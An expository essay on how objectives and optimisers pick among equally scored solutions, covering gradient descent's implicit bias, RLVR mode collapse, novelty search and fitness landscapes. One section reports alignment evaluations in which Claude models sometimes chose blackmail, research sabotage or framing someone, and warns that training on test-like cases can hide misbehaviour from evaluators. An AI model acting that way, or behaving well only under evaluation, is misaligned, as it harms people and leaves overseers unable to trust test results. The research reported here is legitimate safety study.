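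The optimiser approaches the maximum-margin direction slowly. For almost all datasets, the distance to that direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why models can keep improving on new data long after they stop making errors on the training data. The final separator therefore also depends on the number of training steps.

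The choice of loss also affects which solution the optimiser picks. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses, but not for losses that fall towards zero too slowly as $u$ grows. Two losses can therefore have the same set of perfect classifiers and still lead the same optimiser to different ones.

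This bias is often useful. Only some of the directions that fit the training data also work well on new data, and *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard theory guarantees good performance for classifiers with large margins. But the guarantee covers only new data of the same kind as the training data, so it does not help a designer whose true outcome depends on some other kind.

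### Gradient starvation

Large networks can use many features of their inputs, but learning one feature can slow the learning of others. Under the logistic loss, the size of an example's gradient with respect to its margin $u$ is $1/(1 + e^u)$, which is 0.5 when $u$ is 0 and about 0.007 when $u$ is 5. If one feature is enough to bring most examples to $u = 5$, a second feature that would have classified them just as well gets about 1/75 of the gradient it had at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

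The example with the line already shows some of this competition. If the second input is 3 instead of 2, gradient descent ends with a first weight of 0.5 instead of 1, because the second input contributes more of the output. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples.

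A thought experiment in the paper uses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either would give zero loss on the book. Once it has learned to follow the arrows, the loss gives it almost no signal for learning chess, even though the book still contains the information about how to play.

The paper's first experiment used two curved groups of points. In one version, no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary. In the other, a slight shift left a narrow gap between them, and the network learned an almost straight boundary that ran close to the points and did not depend on their vertical positions. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation, a different architecture and switching to Adam all failed to produce a curved boundary, so changing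 the optimiser doesn't always change the result in a useful way.

The paper's remedy is a penalty on large outputs, which stops any single feature from driving the loss close to zero. Networks trained with and without the penalty came closest to a true tie on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Both scored 99.9% on the training images and about 93% on ordinary test images. On test images with small changes designed to cause errors, the networks scored 67.7% with the penalty and 30.1% without it.

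Two better-known results in the paper are not really ties. One uses handwritten digits that a network has to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits are coloured, and the colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while training with the penalty reached 70.0% and 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. Colour alone would do better than that on the training images. The training objective therefore ranked the colour-based network higher, and the penalty helped by changing the ranking. (The researchers also used the test images to tune the penalty, for all the methods they compared.)

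The other result concerns hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,000 training images show blond men. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, but the designer again had to accept a lower original score, as average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Starvation can also help. If the strongest feature is reliable wherever the model is used, ignoring the weaker ones keeps the model from learning coincidences in the training data. Whether the arrows are a problem depends on whether later books have them.

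### Fifty networks with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the two kinds of failure separate names. In a structural failure, a model must use a misleading feature to get the best score on the training task, as with the coloured digits. In underspecification, a training procedure could return many models that score about the same on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and nothing in the procedure separates the good ones from the bad.

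If the problem were structural, networks trained in the same way should all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

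The networks also differed in which images they got wrong. On average, two networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Larger models with much more training data were more accurate, but their accuracy on low-contrast images still varied about twenty times as much as on ordinary ones.

Medical models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed from one another more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten models for skin conditions differed more on one skin type than would be expected by chance, but D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

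If chance decides between solutions that score the same, a designer can train many models and keep the one that does best on an additional test. This helps little if the optimiser's bias decides, as in the example with the line, because fifty runs would all give nearly the same model. The designer then has to change the starting point, the optimiser or the objective.

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue for treating the optimiser as a design choice. Researchers mostly compare optimisers by how fast they lower the loss. The paper recommends studying what kinds of solution each optimiser reaches, and building optimisers that favour solutions with desired properties. The small examples above show that this is possible in principle, but it is harder in a large network because a designer would first have to know which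 property of the weights corresponds to the behaviour they want.

### Many correct answers with the same reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes those that pass more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, so all correct answers to a question score the same. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

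A question can have many correct answers, or many correct routes to one answer. The solution that training searches for is a policy, which here assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its expected reward is the total probability of the correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum expected reward of 1, whether it always gives the same correct answer or chooses evenly among a hundred.

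One might expect training to leave the proportions among correct answers roughly as they were. But gradient ascent changes them even without any luck in sampling. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy with one adjustable number $z_i$ for each answer, whose probability $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to $z_i$ is

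$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. The factor $p_i$ means that if two answers earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger push.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a single wrong answer the rest of the time. Following the exact slopes in very small steps gives these results:

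| Accuracy | How many times as likely A is as B |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 99% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 43 |

The ratio keeps growing as long as there are errors left to remove. Sinha and colleagues describe its growth over time as exponential, but here it is slower because the pushes weaken as the average reward approaches 1. Their broader conclusion still holds here, and B's share of the correct answers shrinks towards zero even though B never scores lower than A.

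Sampling makes this worse. In an experiment by Lochab and colleagues, three correct outputs started out equally likely, and training amplified whichever one happened to appear most often in the early samples. Training also can't reinforce an answer until it appears in a sample. If each question gets a group of 16 samples, an answer with a 3% probability appears in 39% of groups, while one with a 0.1% probability appears in fewer than 2%, so an answer that rare is unlikely to recover.

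Penalising wrong answers does not reliably preserve the variety of correct solutions. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that when training makes an unlikely token (a word fragment, which the model produces one at a time) even less likely, the token that was already the most likely gains the most. Rewarding randomness can preserve variety but reduce accuracy. In a small example with six correct sequences, GRPO ended up producing only one. With a bonus for randomness, it kept all six, but accuracy fell to 48% because the bonus also applied to wrong choices.

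Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, followed the collapse in a case small enough to compute exactly. The outputs were the 27 sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the nine whose first and last symbols matched were valid. The starting model produced a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy could choose each symbol only on the basis of the one before it, so it chose the third without access to the first. The objective was the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

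With a moderate penalty, the policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. With a very weak penalty, it gave 99.6% to 000 alone. Discarding the starting model's invalid outputs would have left the other six valid sequences with about half of the probability.

Dymetman attributes the collapse mainly to the policy's limited memory, and calls the general argument a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. Limited memory explains why the policy could not produce all nine valid sequences without errors, but not why it went from three sequences to one. A policy that picks any first symbol and copies it twice is always valid, and with the right proportions it stays closer to the starting model than one that always produces 000. It therefore scores higher on the full objective, but gradient ascent did not find it. Dymetman also found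 a collapse when the policy had full memory. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced that collapse, so in that version at least, the path the optimiser took was responsible.

### How much variety real models lose

To measure this in language models, researchers have to decide when two correct responses count as different solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose checking program reports whether a response is correct and which solution it uses. The tasks are colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints. Different solutions have different answers in the graph and ingredient tasks, but are different routes to the same answer in the arithmetic and algebra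 tasks.

The team measured diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same question use different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, this probability is $1 - \sum_c q_c^2$. In the example with A and B, it falls from 0.44 at the start to 0.12 at 99% accuracy. Counting the distinct correct answers in a batch would be misleading, because a more accurate model produces more correct answers to count.

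The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with three RLVR methods on each of the five tasks, and repeated every run with five seeds. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. The largest drop was in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and only 22 after training with one of the methods.

Much stronger models also give few different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for eight answers to each of 128 graph problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On Python problems with several hundred known solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions. These results can't show that RLVR is the cause, because the team had no access to the model before that training. The before-and-after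 comparison with the small model is better evidence about the cause.

Losing variety among correct answers can matter if circumstances change after the answer is given, although a user who wants one valid colouring has no use for a second. When the team removed a colour or an ingredient from a task and rechecked sets of eight answers, models trained to keep several solutions were more likely to have one that still worked. Those models had rehearsed one stored example of every correct solution they had found, each equally often. They were also more accurate than models trained without rehearsal, so accuracy did not require a loss of variety. The team acknowledges that the number of solutions is only a rough measure of value, since an additional solution may be costly or risky.

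A narrower range of answers also affects how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, which is central to the dispute over whether RLVR gives models new abilities.

### Good behaviour on the test and elsewhere

Ties become more serious when the score is supposed to measure conduct. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional situations where a model can advance its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. A model that passes may have learned to avoid such acts in general, or it may have learned only how to respond to this kind of story, and its score would be the same either way.

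Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of test runs. Training it on about 10,000 stories similar to the tests, in which the AI never took that option, lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values and ethical obligations, and removed the instructions before training. The AI's actions in these examples were equally good, but it also explained them, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

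Training on a very different dataset of only 3 million tokens gave almost the same test results as training on stories like the test. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI never has to choose whether to do something wrong itself. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit covering many other situations. Training on the stories did not reduce misaligned behaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result.

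Unlike in the earlier examples, these models had different training data and therefore different losses. They tied on the test score, and the choice of data decided which of the tied models the team got. The advice format was not enough by itself. While preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate on the test was 19%, close to where it had started.

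Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, had a similar effect, lowering the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than examples of the behaviour alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. They don't fully understand why, and most of their experiments used small and mid-sized models.

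They also warn that training on cases like the test can remove the bad behaviour from the place where the developers look for it, so a low score is no longer much evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

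## Solutions separated from the start by worse scores

In the row of ten designs, a search that had climbed to design 5 could not reach the higher-scoring design 8, because the route led through a worse score. Researchers in evolutionary computation have called such problems deceptive since the 1980s, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

### A five-bit trap

A five-bit function similar to the Trap function is easy to work through by hand. A string scores 5 if every bit is a one, and otherwise 4 minus the number of ones.

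| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Strings with that many ones | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose a climber tries all five one-bit changes at each step and makes the best one, stopping when none improves the score. From a string with four ones, it adds the missing one and gains 5 points. From a string with three ones, adding a one lowers the score from 1 to 0 and removing a one raises it to 2, so the climber removes ones until none are left. It therefore reaches the best string only if it starts there or at one of the five neighbouring strings, which together make up 6 of the 32 possible starts. From the other 26, it ends at 00000.

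Ten such blocks make a string of 50 bits, whose score is the sum of the blocks' scores. The blocks don't affect one another, so the climber finds the best string only if each block starts in one of the right six states. The probability is $0.1875^{10}$, or about 5 in 100 million. The average run solves about two blocks and scores about 42 out of 50, which could easily be mistaken for a good result. Restarting until the climber succeeds would take about 19 million runs on average, which is feasible, but with twenty blocks it would take about 350 trillion.

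Longer jumps help when the valley is narrow. A climber that can change up to two bits at once solves a single block from half of all starting points. Wide valleys are harder to cross. Kelley studied mutation rates on an objective made of plateaus separated by wide valleys, and even at the best mutation rate, the proved bound on the average waiting time grows exponentially with string length.

### Two meanings of deception

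David Goldberg gave the original definition of deception in 1987. According to *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), it is based on the idea that a genetic algorithm finds small groups of bits that tend to score well, then joins them into larger groups by mixing the bits of two parents. A problem is deceptive in Goldberg's sense if the small groups that score well do not combine into the best design.

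The five-bit trap fits this definition. The table gives the average score of all strings that begin with a given number of zeros or ones.

| Length of the group | Average if it is all zeros | Average if it is all ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1.375 |
| 2 bits | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 bits | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 bits | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Groups of fewer than five bits look better when they are all zeros, so an algorithm that combines good small groups will assemble 00000. But an algorithm given the positions of the blocks could try all 32 settings of each one and solve the 50-bit problem in 320 evaluations. Deception in this sense depends on both the score and which groups of bits the optimiser treats as units.

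Lehman and Stanley use the word more broadly, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable amount of time. Read literally, that would include a flat landscape, or a rising path that is far too long. But they explain the failures more narrowly, arguing that objectives often fail to reward stepping stones, the intermediate designs from which a later, better one can be reached. One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer first has to push both fingers further in, which a score for progress towards freedom would penalise.

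### Ruggedness and wrong rankings

A landscape is rugged if it has many local peaks. Ruggedness and deception often occur together, but either can occur alone. The five-bit trap is deceptive but has only two peaks. An example of ruggedness without deception is a score on six-bit strings that equals the number of ones, minus 2 if that number is odd. For zero to six ones, the scores are 0, −1, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 6. Every string with an even number of ones is a local peak, which makes 32 peaks among 64 strings, so a climber that changes one bit at a time usually gets stuck. A climber that can change one or two bits at a time reaches the best string from every start, because the score generally rises with the number of ones.

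Fitness distance correlation measures this difference. It is the correlation between a design's score and its distance from the best design, so it is close to −1 when the score is a good guide. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality The ND Family of Fitness Landscapes* (Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues, 2006) gives the usual thresholds: a problem counts as deceptive at 0.15 or above and as easy at −0.15 or below. The correlation is 0.59 for the five-bit trap and −0.77 for the bumpy six-bit score, even though half of the six-bit strings are peaks. The measure has known counterexamples. It is also more useful to theorists than to designers, because calculating it requires knowing the best design.

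Beaudoin and colleagues also tested what happens when many neighbouring designs have equal scores. On 16-bit landscapes, these ties made a deceptive problem easier and an easy problem harder. Ties remove information from the score, which helps if that information was misleading. Once the average string had more than about seven equal neighbours out of 16, a genetic algorithm succeeded in about 70% of runs on both kinds of problem.

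Deception also differs from a wrong ranking, such as the one that put design 4 below its neighbour in the row of ten, because a deceptive score still ranks the best design first. A different optimiser might therefore find that design.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's response to deception was to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards a design for behaving differently from the designs that came before it. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes, where they defined a robot's behaviour as the position in which it ends its run. The search then repeats four steps:

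1. Run every controller in the population and record where its robot finishes.
2. Give each controller a novelty score, which is the average distance from its robot's final position to the $k$ nearest final positions in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Add a controller to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
4. Let the controllers with the highest novelty scores reproduce, with mutations.

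If $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the nearest neighbours of behaviour $x$, its novelty is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and earlier robots finished 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that finishes at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. One that finishes at 7 metres has a novelty of 4.5, so it is more likely to reproduce, wherever the goal is. But after several of its descendants have also finished near 7 metres, finishing there has almost no novelty. If the score is instead closeness to the goal, a dead end near the goal keeps its high score however many robots have already finished there. Novelty is still an objective, but the novelty of a given position depends on where earlier robots finished.

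Lehman and Stanley argue that this is much better than trying every possible design, because a huge number of different controllers lead to the same final position, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than designs. They also used NEAT, which evolves neural networks by starting with small ones and gradually adding neurons and connections, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

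### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an ordinary objective on robots in mazes. The objective gave a controller a higher score the closer its robot finished to the goal in a straight line. Each controller was a neural network that set the robot's turning and speed, and each robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. Both of the main mazes had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, a robot also had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. As a control, they ran the same algorithm with random scores.

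| Maze | Distance to goal | Random scores | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with outer walls opened | 2 of 100 | not tested | 5 of 100 |

On the medium maze, distance to the goal guided the search much better than random scores did. However, it was slower than novelty search, taking about 56,000 evaluations on average compared with 18,000.

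On the hard maze, the distance score was no more useful than random scores. All three scores were tested with the same algorithm, settings and space of possible controllers, so novelty search's 39 successes show that the space contained working controllers and that the algorithm could find them. With a budget of 250,000 evaluations and $\alpha$ at 0.5, solving this maze is within reach for novelty search but not for the distance score. Restarting the distance-based search would eventually work, but it would take up to about 3.3 million evaluations per success, compared with about 42,000 for novelty search. NEAT already protects variety by making similar networks share their scores, but this did not prevent the failure.

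Opening the outer walls removed nearly all of novelty search's advantage. Robots could now leave the maze, so they could easily do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search therefore depends on the task to limit the range of possible behaviours. The distance score did no better in the open maze, so novelty search's failure there is not a reason to return to the distance score.

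Another experiment helps explain what was wrong with the distance score. Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on the hard maze again, but described each robot's behaviour only by its final distance from the goal, and the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end may be as far from the goal as a robot on the right route, so once the search has recorded the one in the dead end, the other no longer counts as new.

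Recording the robot's finishing position less precisely did much less harm. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and recorded only which square a robot finished in, the search needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, three times the usual number. It was still far more reliable than the distance-based search. They tried 24 grid sizes, and only 4 of 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Unlike a distance, which can group places on opposite sides of the maze, a grid square groups only places that are close together.

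Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results can't show how common deception is. A designer with a map could avoid the problem by scoring robots on the distance left along the corridors, which falls steadily on the right route. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, accept that a better objective is conceivable, but explain that the mazes represent problems where nobody knows the right intermediate steps. They had already seen a similar failure with pictures from the website Picbreeder. They also warn that novelty search can get lost in very large spaces. In the same mazes, a person choosing promising behaviours from candidates supplied by novelty search found solutions three to four times as fast as novelty search alone.

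Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Later methods such as MAP-Elites reward quality as well as variety.

### Deception without a proxy

Straight-line distance is a crude measure of progress through a maze, but Lehman and Stanley's other experiment used a more direct measure. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot whose task was to get as far as possible in 15 seconds, and the ordinary objective was based on that distance. Novelty search recorded the robot's position once a second and rewarded new patterns of movement, including new ways of falling over.

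Over 50 runs, controllers evolved for distance averaged 2.88 metres, and those from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres. The best travelled 6.8 and 13.7 metres respectively. A robot that falls forwards covers some ground at once, while one that is starting to swing its legs rhythmically usually just falls over. More than 40% of the distance-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, whereas 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait. A score can therefore measure the true outcome perfectly and still guide the search poorly.

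### Controllers that never learn or remember

Deception can also exclude a whole family of designs. In a T-maze, an agent goes up a corridor and turns left or right at the end, where a reward is on one side. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, made three versions of this task that required communication, memory or learning to do well.

In the memory version, the agent received signal A or B, then signal X or Y, and only then began to move. The reward was on the left after A and X, and on the right after any other combination. If all four combinations are equally common, always turning right finds the reward 75% of the time. So does turning left only when the second signal is X, or only when the first is A. To do better than 75%, an agent has to store the first signal, combine it with the second and act on the result, and an agent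 that mixes up the signals does worse than 75%.

Evolution for reward often produced agents that always turned the same way. Its success rate was below 20%, while novelty search reached about 79% for communication, 81% for memory and 57% for learning. Many ancestors of the successful agents scored worse than their own parents. For example, one useful step towards communication was an agent that went to the opposite side after some of the signals. Selection for reward would tend to remove such an agent.

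Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, describe the same problem in evolving the ability to learn. At first, it is easier to raise the score with a fixed habit that suits the task than with the ability to learn. Suppose the reward is on the left for 16 trials and then on the right for 4. An agent that always goes left scores 16 out of 20. One that starts on the left and changes sides whenever it misses the reward scores 19, because its only mistake comes when the reward moves. But an agent that has evolved a way of changing sides, and has not yet connected it to the reward, might alternate and score only 10. In a T-maze with adjustable deception, Risi and colleagues found that novelty search did significantly better than search for reward. Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty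 Search*, later identified behaviours that novelty search found and reward-based search missed, and that could serve as stepping stones to learning.

The objective correctly ranks working learners above agents with fixed habits. It still keeps the optimiser from reaching them, because early versions of the learners score worse than the fixed agents. Someone who saw only the results of the reward-based runs might conclude that these networks could not learn or remember. But the exclusion applies to a particular optimiser. Developers routinely use gradient descent to train networks with memory, and it adjusts all the weights at once and can use much more detailed feedback than one score per agent.

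### Ways round the valleys in proteins

These examples may exaggerate the problem, because realistic search spaces often have many more directions to move in. Suppose a design has two positions. The current design, ab, scores 2, and AB scores 5, but the two designs between them, Ab and aB, both score 1, so a climber can't reach AB. If the first position can also be C, and Cb scores 3 and CB scores 4, the climber can go from ab to Cb, then CB, then AB. This route takes three steps instead of two, but the score rises at each one.

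Biologists can test whether such detours exist by making every variant of part of a gene and measuring each one. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together greatly increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime. They made all 32 combinations. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, and resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them.

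Most of the other orders fail at the first step. Three of the five mutations bring no measurable gain when they come first, which rules out 72 orders. One of these, M182T, does not help by itself, but after the mutation G238S it raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. These three first steps hardly change resistance, so they are closer to ties than to drops. Weinreich and colleagues ruled out steps without a gain, so a process that sometimes accepted them would have more routes.

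Selection can still reach the best variant, although 102 of the 120 orders are closed. Each of the other 31 combinations has at least one mutation that improves it, so the landscape has a single peak and selection can't get stuck before reaching it. The study therefore shows that an objective can limit the routes to a solution without making the solution unreachable. It covers only five mutations, so it can't show whether others would open more routes or lead to different peaks.

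Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, covered far more variants. They changed nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* that makes an enzyme blocked by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Four possible letters at each of nine positions give 262,144 variants, and they measured 99.7% of them. They found 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape would have. Of these, 408 were less fit than the natural version of the gene, and only 74 were high peaks.

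In simulations, more than 75% of populations reached a high peak, though by Wright's reasoning most should get stuck on low ones. A typical high peak could be reached by rising steps from more than 93,000 variants, or 69% of the landscape that the team analysed, while a typical low peak could be reached from only 28. The detours were also short, as the shortest rising path to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations and the direct distance averaged 6.06.

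The two studies' findings are closer than you would expect from their titles. In Papkou and colleagues' data, among variants with some rising path to a peak, 21% of the direct paths were open at a distance of five mutations, compared with 15% for Weinreich and colleagues' five mutations. At nine mutations, the share in Papkou and colleagues' data fell to 1%, but nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% is still more than 3,600 paths, and a search needs only one.

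In other landscapes, high peaks are harder to reach. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, the shortest rising paths to high peaks are on average about two mutations longer than the direct distance. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports that high peaks make up 0.4% to 2.8% of all peaks and the rising paths to them are often indirect.

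Papkou and colleagues also had to leave out about half of their variants, mostly ones where the enzyme did not work and no single mutation would repair it. A population that started at one of these nonfunctional variants would have no single mutation that raised its score. Extra dimensions provide a detour only if changes in some of them affect the score differently from the changes already available. In the 20-bit Trap, twenty different one-bit changes are possible at every point, but changing any zero to a one lowers the score unless it is the last remaining zero.

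### Local minima in large neural networks

Gradient descent can move a large neural network in millions or billions of directions, and it usually reaches a very low training loss. Researchers used to worry that it would get stuck in bad local minima, points where the loss is lower than at every nearby point but much higher than it could be elsewhere. Even when Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels in 2017, the networks learned to reproduce almost all of them.

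Part of the explanation is that a flat point, where all the slopes are zero, is a minimum only if the loss does not fall in any direction. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so gradient descent can escape, although it may slow down first. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, a flat point in 10 dimensions would have about a one in a thousand chance of being a minimum. In 1,000 dimensions, the chance would be about $10^{-301}$. Real networks are not random in this way, but in 2014 Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues found a related pattern in small networks, where flat points with higher loss had more directions leading down from them.

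Extra weights can also create a path around a barrier. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, $ab$, and the target is 1. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit perfectly, but any continuous path between them passes through a point where one weight is zero and the squared error is 1. A second pair of weights makes the output $ab + cd$. Starting from $a = b = 1$ and $c = d = 0$, the model can gradually raise $c$ and $d$ to 1 while lowering $a$ and $b$ to 0, keeping the sum at 1. It can then lower $a$ and $b$ to −1 while returning $c$ and $d$ to 0, again keeping the sum at 1, so the error stays at zero throughout.

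Something similar seems to happen in real networks. In 2018, two teams, one led by Draxler and the other by Garipov, connected separately trained image classifiers by curved paths along which the loss stayed almost as low as at the ends. The loss was much higher along the straight lines between the same networks.

Bad local minima exist, especially in networks with no spare capacity. Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that some small networks have them even when the training data come from a network of the same size. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, but much less often when the network had a few more neurons than the task required.

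All of this evidence concerns the loss on a fixed set of training examples, where each example contributes its own error signal. The maze robots and the T-maze agents were neural networks too, but each received only one score for a whole run or series of runs, and their experience depended on what they did. Adding weights to an agent that always turns left does not give it examples of what happens when it turns right.

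## The argument that scoring progress towards a goal hides the way to it

Lehman and Stanley built their mazes with dead ends near the goal, but they drew a much broader conclusion from them. They argue that scoring designs by closeness to a goal tends to fail whenever the goal is ambitious enough. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states this as a general pattern: the more ambitious the objective, the less its slope tells the search about where to go. The argument has four steps:

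1. A search can reach an ambitious solution only through stepping stones.
2. These stepping stones often do not resemble the goal.
3. A score for closeness to the goal ranks them low, so the search discards them.
4. A search led by that score will therefore not reach the goal.

This argument goes further than the maze results because it does not depend on anyone having designed the problem to mislead the optimiser. Much of the evidence for it comes from a website for breeding pictures.

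### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder was a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016 and had no overall target. It showed visitors 15 pictures, they chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated those to produce 15 new pictures. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and other people could go on breeding from it.

Each picture came from a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's brightness and, in later versions, its colour. Its neurons use functions that make regular patterns easy to draw. One such function, $2e^{-x^2}-1$, gives about 0.56 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = -0.5$, so any pattern computed from it alone is symmetric from left to right. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, mutated the networks.

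The best-known result is a picture of a skull, bred over 74 generations from ancestors that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) traces a picture of a car back through pictures of a frog, an eye and a face.

### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six Picbreeder pictures and made each the target of an automatic search. They used Picbreeder's own mutation code and type of network, so the search space contained every target.

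The score compared the brightness of each pixel on a 128-by-128 grid, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If a feature had the value $c$ in the candidate and $t$ in the target, the difference counted as $1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$. The score was 1 minus the square of the average difference, and a run succeeded if it scored above 0.75. (Woolley and Stanley describe this as an average error of 5.75%. By the formula as printed, an error of about 14% on every feature would pass, so the standard may have been more lenient than that.)

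Each target got 20 runs with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations, or as many as 4.5 million pictures per run.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations on Picbreeder | Average generations when successful | Connections on Picbreeder | Average connections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
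| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
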